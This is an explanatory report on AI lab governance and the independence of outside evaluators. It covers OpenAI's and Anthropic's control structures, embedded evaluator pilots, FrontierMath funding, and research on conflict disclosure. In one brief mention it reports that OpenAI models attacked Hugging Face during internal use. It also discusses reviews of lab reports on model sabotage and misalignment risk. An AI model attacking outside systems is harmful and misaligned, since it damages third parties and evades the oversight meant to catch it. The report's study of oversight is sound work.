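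The other example could be far more expensive. In July OpenAI reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.6 billion if the company is valued at $852 billion. If the company issued new shares, all its owners would share the cost, and the Foundation would bear about $9.5 billion of it. If the Foundation handed over its own shares, it would bear the whole $42.6 billion. OpenAI has not said which it intends. Because the shared directors owe loyalty to both the Foundation and the company, people without seats on the company's board should make that choice.

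The Foundation could reduce its dependence on OpenAI by selling part of its financial stake and investing the money elsewhere. Its control comes from holding the Class N shares, so it could presumably sell much of that stake and still appoint the company's directors. It would miss some of the gains if OpenAI kept growing, and a large sale might lower the share price. But it would have more cash for grants and less to lose from halting a release.

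The best argument for OpenAI's design is that an identifiable group has the legal right to stop a dangerous model and has delayed releases at least twice. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) argued that the concessions would protect charitable assets and ensure that safety came first. Even Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), though it still thought the result contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition's most serious objection now is that the SSC may have the right to stop a launch but lack the staff to know when it should.

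### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic applied to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange in October 2026. Its draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares that separate voting rights from financial rights. Anthropic's Class N shares normally carry no votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares carry control.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
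|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including buyers in the listing | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

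On a board of nine, the trust would choose at least five directors, and the founders would have enough votes to choose the rest. Investors who bought Class A shares could not outvote the trust or the founders, even if all those investors voted together.

According to the prospectus, the trustees are meant to be independent and "financially disinterested", and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. If Anthropic's value fell by 5% because it delayed a model, the trustees would lose nothing. The trust also has no endowment of Anthropic shares to protect, so it avoids the institutional conflict that the OpenAI Foundation has.

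The trustees have less direct power than the SSC. They can elect and remove directors, but they would need those directors to stop a launch. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them and hope the new board acted before the launch. That would be a drastic response to a disagreement over one model, and it could easily take too long. The trust is better suited to shaping the board over several years.

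The directors Anthropic's trust elects also work under a looser rule. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and, according to its prospectus, must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. These directors may therefore consider what a delay would cost investors, which an OpenAI director may not do on a safety issue. The prospectus describes the trustees as disinterested, but the directors they choose may still own shares, since listed companies often pay directors partly in stock.

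### Who could overrule the trust

The prospectus gives the trust authority over its directors "generally", which leaves room for exceptions. When Anthropic introduced the LTBT in 2023, it described failsafe provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended them as a way to correct mistakes in an untested arrangement. The concern is reasonable because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise keep a bad system going indefinitely.

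If such a provision remains after the listing, its effect will depend on whether the founders' Class F votes count. Suppose weakening the trust required 75% of all stockholder votes. The founders would already have 50.1%, so they would need another 24.9%, or about half of the votes that everyone else holds. If the founders' votes did not count, weakening the trust would require 75% of the other stockholders' votes. Counting the founders' votes would therefore make the trust much more dependent on their goodwill.

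The founders' company has seven members, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. If it decides by simple majority, four people could control 50.1% of the votes on a merger. The share pays them nothing, but they still have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Giving the founders these votes also has a sensible purpose, because it stops an investor from buying enough shares to force the company to put profit first, though only while the founders want to resist.

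Because of this structure, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Controlled companies do not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, though they still need an independent audit committee. The trust could still fill most of the board with independent people, but investors would be relying on the trustees to do so rather than on the exchange to require it.

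### Deals with Anthropic's own insiders

Anthropic's prospectus must disclose insider deals above the SEC's $120,000 threshold, but the company's share classes could leave a gap. An investor counts as a large shareholder only if it owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A strategic partner might hold billions of dollars of non-voting Class N shares and sell Anthropic billions of dollars of computing. Its stake alone might not make it a related person, although it would have the same mixed incentives as the investors that supply OpenAI. Accounting standards use a broader test of influence, so the deal could still appear in the notes to Anthropic's accounts.

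The trust could be useful when a founder has the conflict of interest. Suppose Anthropic wanted to buy a start-up that one of its founders partly owned. A committee of directors chosen by the trust could hire its own advisers and reject the deal, and the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those directors. SpaceX's minority shareholders have no such protection from Musk. The committee would still need to take over the negotiation early, as with any executive's deal.

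Delaware's 2025 law could make the founders' role more important in such a deal. Their company would hold a majority of votes on most matters, while the trust could elect most of the board. Both might count as controllers under the law's new definition. If shareholders rather than a committee voted on the deal, the founders' votes would not count as disinterested.

### What disinterested trustees still need

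A trustee who owns no shares in a lab may still have reasons to avoid conflict with it. She might run a charity that receives donations from Anthropic's staff, or hope that the company will support her research. Friendship and shared beliefs can also make her less critical. A ban on owning shares doesn't address these problems, so trustees should also disclose their outside jobs and funders.

Outside jobs have already affected who serves on the LTBT. Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, was one of its first five trustees but stepped down within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano, another original trustee, left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. He has now been involved in overseeing both labs. Few people have the right expertise, so such overlaps are hard to avoid, and a rule against past ties would exclude many of those who understand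 the models best.

Choosing the trustees is a harder problem. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trust's original rules let trustees elect their successors. This protects later trustees from investors, but people tend to choose successors who think as they do. If the founders picked people who trusted them, that attitude could last long after the first trustees left. An outside nominating body could widen the choice, though it would need to be independent of both Anthropic and its rivals.

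The biggest problem for Anthropic's trustees may be getting information. They do not run the company, and the directors they elect learn about its models mainly from managers who want to launch them. At OpenAI, Kolter at least has a written right to attend the company's board meetings and see its directors' papers, but he would still need employees to recognise a warning sign and pass it on. Anthropic's trustees need similar access, their own technical staff, and permission to speak to employees without going through management.

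Financial pressure on both labs is likely to increase as they sell shares to the public. Anthropic lost $1.26 billion from its operations on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). The study, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests.

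Kolter's testimony is a partial answer to her, since a company that always followed the market would not have accepted two formal delays. It is weaker evidence if the delays did OpenAI little harm. The trust has no comparable public record of stopping a launch. Its defenders can fairly reply that trustees may do their work by choosing careful directors, which would make open confrontations rare. But a weak trust would also have few confrontations, so investors who see only the results would struggle to tell whether the trust is effective or weak.

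Each company could copy part of the other's structure. OpenAI could fill its Safety and Security Committee entirely with people who sit only on the Foundation's board and have no business ties to the company. Anthropic could give its trustees, or a committee they appoint, a direct right to halt a release. It could also require its directors to ignore the cost to shareholders when safety is at stake. Both companies would also have to pay for staff who can examine a model before its developers have decided to launch it.

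## How do outside evaluators stay independent of the labs they assess?

Outside evaluators can examine a lab's models without working for the managers who want to release them. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees both need such assessments. But evaluators need money and access to models, and a lab that provides either can attach conditions. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks AI progress, accepted conditions from OpenAI that it later promised not to accept again.

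### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark, a standard set of test problems, to measure how well AI models do advanced mathematics. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owns these problems and can see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 held-out problems. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

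The contract also barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. In the meantime, press reports said the problems were being kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Epoch credited OpenAI in December but did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

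More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. They signed nondisclosure agreements and avoided emailing problems to prevent leaks. Many did not know that an AI company was paying for the work. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them this, but Epoch acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it disclosed the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. A mathematician who thinks AI is advancing too fast might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, but she could not make that choice if Epoch had not told her about the funding.

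Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the FrontierMath problems. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, though outsiders would still have struggled to check it. A ban on training also doesn't stop a lab from using the problems to choose between models. If a lab builds ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest FrontierMath score, that score will probably overstate how well the model does on new problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, though it had an opportunity to do so that its competitors lacked.

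Epoch can partly check for an unfair advantage by comparing a model's score on the held-out problems with its score on the rest. When OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch was still preparing the held-out set and had not verified the result. Fifty problems are also too few to reveal a small advantage. A model that could solve 25% of all such problems might easily score from 14% to 38% on a random 50.

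In June 2025 Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. It also planned to tell all contributors who was paying, and to name the funders of any benchmark it released. Under the existing deal, OpenAI was still the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, and would also have sole access to a harder set of problems due later. Epoch admitted that this had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models.

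Epoch still does paid work for the labs whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data, along with work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic in recent years. Epoch requires full editorial control over anything it can publish from such work. It discloses the size of the larger donations it receives but not what each lab paid, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from labs.

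Epoch also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that the gains would give it more to spend if AI advances quickly, when its work would matter most. That hedge is sensible for a group that only studies AI, but Epoch also scores companies' models. This creates an institutional conflict, since a good score could raise the price of shares it owns.

### Should labs pay their evaluators?

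METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier labs. It says independent funding is crucial to choosing the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. An evaluator funded by donations can also publish a critical report without losing a customer.

Donors can have ties to labs too. Coefficient Giving, whose main backer was an early investor in Anthropic, gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026. A donor is less likely than a lab to care about one test result, but an evaluator with a dominant donor may hesitate to criticise companies that donor has a stake in.

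Apollo Research generally charges a market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It considers having clients pay the best available option until other mechanisms become practical. This argument has some force, because evaluating labs for free subsidises very rich companies. If six evaluators cost $300,000 each a year, donors who pay for them save a lab $1.8 million a year. Donors may also lose interest, while labs will need testing for as long as they release models.

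Apollo refuses fees that depend on its findings, which removes the most obvious incentive to please a lab, but an evaluator can still lose future contracts over a damaging report. For example, an evaluator that earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one lab, could lose 40% of its income if that lab paid this year's fee in full and hired someone else next year. Ten clients paying $1 million each would make the evaluator safer, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

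Auditors have the same problem, because listed companies pay their own auditors. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from other services to the energy company Enron than from auditing it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors and created a regulator to inspect their work, but it still let companies pay for their own audits.

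Credit-rating agencies are a worse precedent. Investors originally paid them, but from the 1970s they increasingly charged the companies and banks whose debt they rated. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its business to another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Fees do not explain all their mistakes, because they also relied on poor models and underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices.

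These cases suggest that payment by the client is most dangerous when the client can shop around for an assessor and nobody inspects the assessor's work. In this respect, AI evaluation is closer to credit rating than to auditing. A lab can often decide whether to have an outside evaluation, who conducts it and whether to repeat it, whereas a listed company must have an audit.

The ban on auditors' other services is also relevant to Apollo, which offers a product called Watcher. If a lab bought Watcher while Apollo was assessing it, Apollo would have a second reason to keep the lab happy. Apollo's published rules bar separate grants and investments from labs it evaluates but do not mention product sales.

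Instead of hiring evaluators directly, labs could pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators and sets their fees. The labs would still bear the cost, but evaluators would depend on the fund for their next job. The fund would need directors without ties to the labs, and the labs would have to accept evaluators they had not chosen.

### Why unpaid evaluators still depend on labs

METR still accepts free tokens from labs. If a lab gave $2 million of tokens to an evaluator with a cash budget of $10 million, the tokens would make up a sixth of the evaluator's resources. An evaluator could pay for its tokens instead, but it would still need a lab's agreement to get access to an unreleased model or the lab's internal records.

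In METR's early 2026 pilot of frontier risk assessments, any lab could withdraw without the public being told, which gave the labs a lot of bargaining power. Suppose five labs join such a project and the one with the weakest safeguards leaves after seeing the draft. The published report would cover only the other four, and readers would think the industry safer than it is.

METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, but its report on the pilot did not cover Amazon. Amazon may have taken part in separate work. However, when a rule lets companies withdraw without public notice, readers can't draw any conclusion from a company's absence from the report.

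The rule probably made labs more willing to join a voluntary experiment. METR could have kept most of that benefit by naming the participants at the start and making any withdrawal public. Fewer labs might have joined, but readers would have known which ones refused to continue. METR acknowledged the pressure to stay on good terms with labs. Donations do not protect an evaluator from that pressure, because a lab can still refuse to cooperate next time.

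Evaluators also rely on labs to tell them the truth. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it had to assume that the company was answering many questions in good faith. METR warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

METR has responded partly by publishing more about how it works. In May 2026 it released both the first and final versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026).

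METR's later reviews of Anthropic show that a lab can have the right to interfere with a review without using it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments. But METR based this review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so the review contained little new information for Anthropic to protect.

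### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". It had recently promised stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It said evaluators could examine this information privately and publish their evidence and conclusions.

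Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic may require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

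Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes where the team works and what it can see. But METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas bank examiners work for a government body with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them after a critical report.

The arrangement soon produced findings that were awkward for Anthropic. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A second METR report that day, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, led to calls for new regulation.

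The second report also shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

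Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a lab speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals. But readers had to trust METR's judgement on evidence that could be interpreted in several ways. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a lab would find it harder to rely on an "overly-friendly" one. By her standard, the November report was a compromise, but METR described what was missing, which makes the report much more useful than one with unmarked gaps.

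### The evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Apollo Research argued that such tests were no longer enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack arose well before outsiders usually test a model, so only an evaluator already inside the company could have caught it.

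In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them.

All four may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A dash in the table means the cited sources do not establish the point.

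| Evaluator and lab | Staff and duration | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | METR takes no money from labs; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | — | OpenAI decides whether to confirm what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | — | METR takes no money from labs | First assessment covers a single training run |
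| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's terms are the clearest. It isn't taking payment for its pilot with OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a lab could also use this power to keep out a tough critic. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it plans to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

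Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in one, the public might not hear about it unless OpenAI released the model. The Hugging Face attack happened during this kind of internal use.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This is an improvement because it gives the committee a source of information other than the company's staff. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, which Transluce calls independent even though the Foundation's board and the company's board share members.

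*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under a stricter term on interviews, Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

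Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her manager ignored a warning about a model. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo must leave the claim out of its report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives it some control over evidence from its own staff.

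OpenAI also pre-approves the employees Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may well deter an employee who wants to complain about her manager. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four had access to the company's internal Slack messages.

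OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and he considers the assessors credible, but he does not think it fulfils Altman's promise. That seems right, because assessors must ask for approval to speak to other employees and cannot read their messages, restrictions that ordinary employees would not usually face.

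Apollo's defence is that it can tell the public about these limits. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Readers who know that Apollo could not see internal messages will give less weight to a finding that it saw no sign of concealment. But disclosing the limits does not supply the missing evidence, and OpenAI can keep the same limits next year.

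OpenAI's agreement with METR gives the evaluator more freedom but a narrower scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI decides which run METR sees, but METR can choose what to investigate within it, so OpenAI can't steer METR away from a particular problem there.

Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

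The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a founder with 10% of the company would have received $500 million from such a sale, and the owners may still hope for another offer. Goodfire could reduce this conflict of interest by promising not to discuss a sale to OpenAI during the assessment or for a year afterwards. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", but a rule that only made employees wait before changing jobs would not cover a sale of the company.

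### How long a lab may delay a report

In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One was that companies should have time to fix problems before the findings come out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often follow a similar practice, because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers.

Delaying publication is harder to justify when a report concerns a company's decisions. If the finding is that managers ignored a warning, there may be no flaw to fix before publishing it. A long delay can also make the report too late to influence a decision. If an evaluator finds a serious problem two weeks before a model launches but must wait 90 days to publish, the public would use the model for about 11 weeks without knowing about the problem.

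A contract could set a maximum delay on publishing an evaluator's findings and end the delay early if the lab releases the model. The evaluator could also publish its general conclusion at once and hold back only the details that would help an attacker. In either case, the contract should let the evaluator publish whatever it held back once the delay ends, without needing the lab's consent.

### What independence standards would forbid

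The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators used the same format, readers could compare their access, funding and freedom to publish. A lab would also find it harder to present a brief review of its own documents as a full investigation.

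Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of labs. In January 2026, AVERI proposed grading audits by how much confidence they can support. At the lower levels, an auditor relies largely on information the company provides, while the highest level is meant to withstand deliberate deception. METR's October review would presumably rank near the bottom because it used only Anthropic's own risk report, even though Anthropic redacted nothing.

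A grading system helps readers judge how far to trust an audit, but it does not by itself ban auditors with conflicts of interest. The clearest bans are in the evaluators' own policies and in Anthropic's test of who counts as independent.

| Rule | Who applies it | Example of what it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| No equity in a company under evaluation | Anthropic, for its evaluators | A testing body that owns shares in Google's parent company evaluates Google's models |
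| No pay that depends on results | Apollo Research | A lab pays a bonus for a favourable report |
| No donations from frontier lab employees | METR | An OpenAI researcher gives money to a body that tests OpenAI |
| Keep ownership of new benchmarks and give labs equal access | Epoch AI | A repeat of OpenAI's FrontierMath contract |
| Name a benchmark's funders at release | Epoch AI | A repeat of FrontierMath's launch in November 2024 |

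If all evaluators adopted all these rules, Apollo could still charge labs a fixed fee, and Goodfire could still work for a lab that had tried to buy it. Epoch would have to sell any shares it owned in companies it tests. The rules would not stop a lab from vetoing a report or leaving a project without comment, and those powers can distort what the public learns more than a fee does.

Anthropic's test also excludes evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally. A strict reading could rule out METR's own team, which works at Anthropic with Anthropic's equipment and can see only what Anthropic lets it see. An embedded evaluator can't avoid that kind of dependence, but a standard could limit the harm. If the lab ends the project early, the standard could let the evaluator keep its notes and publish its existing findings, and require both sides to announce that the project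 has ended.

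## Do disclosure and recusal work?

AI research bodies mostly handle conflicts of interest by asking people to disclose them and recuse themselves from decisions. Disclosure works best when it leads people to give up the conflict, or when someone can punish bad advice. If people can't avoid the conflict, disclosing it can make their advice worse. There is less evidence about recusal, but data from charities and scientific journals show that people sometimes fail to recuse themselves when they should.

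Most of this research comes from medicine, laboratory experiments and charities. Studies of AI mainly count researchers' ties to industry and don't measure the effects of those ties.

### How sponsorship affects medical research

The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine, because companies pay for many drug trials and most trial reports name the funder. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

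Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and the evidence for the second as low quality.

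An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reported an odds ratio of 4.05. This looks like a much larger effect partly because odds ratios make differences between common outcomes look bigger than they are. If half of independent studies were favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that 80% of sponsored studies were.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues also published the Cochrane review in a medical journal, but their search ended in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers newer research, including 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Of the trials funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison leaves out trials with no industry funding, so it can't show the whole effect of sponsorship.

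None of these studies assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may choose to test products they already expect to work, which would produce favourable results without any bias. But this would not explain why conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies. On Cochrane's figures, if 90 of every 100 independent studies drew conclusions that fitted their results, about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies would do so.

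The usual quality checks did not reveal the problem. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). A company can run a careful trial that compares its drug with a poor alternative, or leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, and the 2003 review gave both as explanations. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the Cochrane team noted that sponsors can also influence how researchers frame a question or describe a result.

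A lab could do something similar by comparing its new model with a rival's older one, and someone who checked only the scoring would find nothing wrong.

### Why disclosure can backfire

In theory, disclosure lets people discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students were advisers and examined each jar closely. The others, the estimators, saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away, then estimated its value with the help of an adviser's suggestion.

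Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when their estimator guessed too high. The conflicted advisers' suggestions averaged $20.16 when estimators did not know about the conflict and $24.16 when they did.

Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, which wasn't enough to offset the extra $4.00. The warning raised their average error from $5.14 to $6.69.

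Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected listeners to discount the advice and raised their suggestions to compensate, and they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, even if they know it is biased.

In the coin experiment, even advisers without a conflict undervalued most of the jars, so an inflated suggestion could bring an estimator closer to the true value by accident. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) therefore included a test with house prices, which people can judge better. Advisers who disclosed a conflict again gave more inflated advice, and estimators again discounted it too little.

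### When disclosure helps

Advisers in those experiments could not refuse the conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare*. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser had a conflict, and disclosure backfired as before and also reduced trust in the advisers.

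In the second experiment, with 101 pairs of advisers and listeners, advisers could avoid the conflict by choosing to be paid for accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. The share of listeners who got the answer right was 14% without disclosure and 35% with it.

In the third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16% with compulsory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well, at 23%, but listeners learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so silence looked suspicious. An optional statement at the end of a report puts less pressure on an evaluator, because many readers won't notice it's missing.

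In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) paired 202 students as investors and advisers. An investor who distrusted the advice could refuse to invest, which cost the adviser a bonus. Some investors could also pay to have an adviser fined for bad advice.

The table compares how biased the advice was in each case. For the coin experiment, the figure is the gap between an adviser's suggestion and their own estimate. For the others, it is the gap between the advice and the correct or unbiased answer.

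| Experiment | What people could do about the conflict | Bias without disclosure | Bias with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cain and colleagues, coins | Nothing | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Sah and Loewenstein, first experiment | Nothing | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Sah and Loewenstein, second experiment | Advisers could refuse the conflict | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Church and Kuang, no fines | Investors could refuse to invest | 20 points | 15 points |
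| Church and Kuang, with fines | Investors could refuse to invest or have the adviser fined | 20 points | 10 points |

The drop from 20 to 15 points could easily be due to chance, but the advice was clearly better when Church and Kuang combined disclosure with fines. Fines alone made no difference, presumably because investors who knew of no conflict had little reason to suspect their advisers. With both, investors still discounted biased advice far too little, and they did better mainly because the advisers behaved better.

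Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such positive results apply outside experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A researcher with shares in an AI lab may sincerely believe that its model is safe, and it would be hard to prove that her shares had influenced her. Church and Kuang also acknowledge that fines deter less when it is hard to tell biased advice from an honest mistake.

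Real-world evidence on disclosure is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on the effects of American laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, including generic versions. A federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

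In states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more than $100 received more. This suggests that disclosure mainly discourages people who have little to lose by giving up the money, in which case it would do least to reduce the largest conflicts.

These findings also offer some indirect support for recusal. Robertson (2011) found that an unbiased adviser improved laypeople's decisions more than anything else did. He recommends second opinions and keeping experts unaware of which side is paying them. Recusal is similar because it replaces the biased person instead of leaving everyone else to correct for the bias.

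### What studies of charities show about boards

The Urban Institute's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* reports on Francie Ostrower's 2005 survey of more than 5,100 charities. About 21% had bought goods, services or property from companies linked to their board members. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 71% did not require board members to disclose financial interests in organisations that did business with the charity.

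Almost half of large nonprofits made deals with board members, and a third of those deals went ahead without the other members' prior approval (Panepento and Fain, 2007, *Insider Deals Are Common Among Nonprofit Boards, Study Finds*). Recusal could not have protected the nonprofits in those unapproved deals, because there was no vote for the interested member to sit out.

Actual practices may have been worse than the survey found, because charities chose whether to take part and described their own conduct. Ostrower warned that this would make the results look too good, as the Nonprofit Law Blog notes. The survey is also two decades old. Some insider deals favour the charity, as OpenResearch's cheap loans did, so counting the deals doesn't establish how many were bad.

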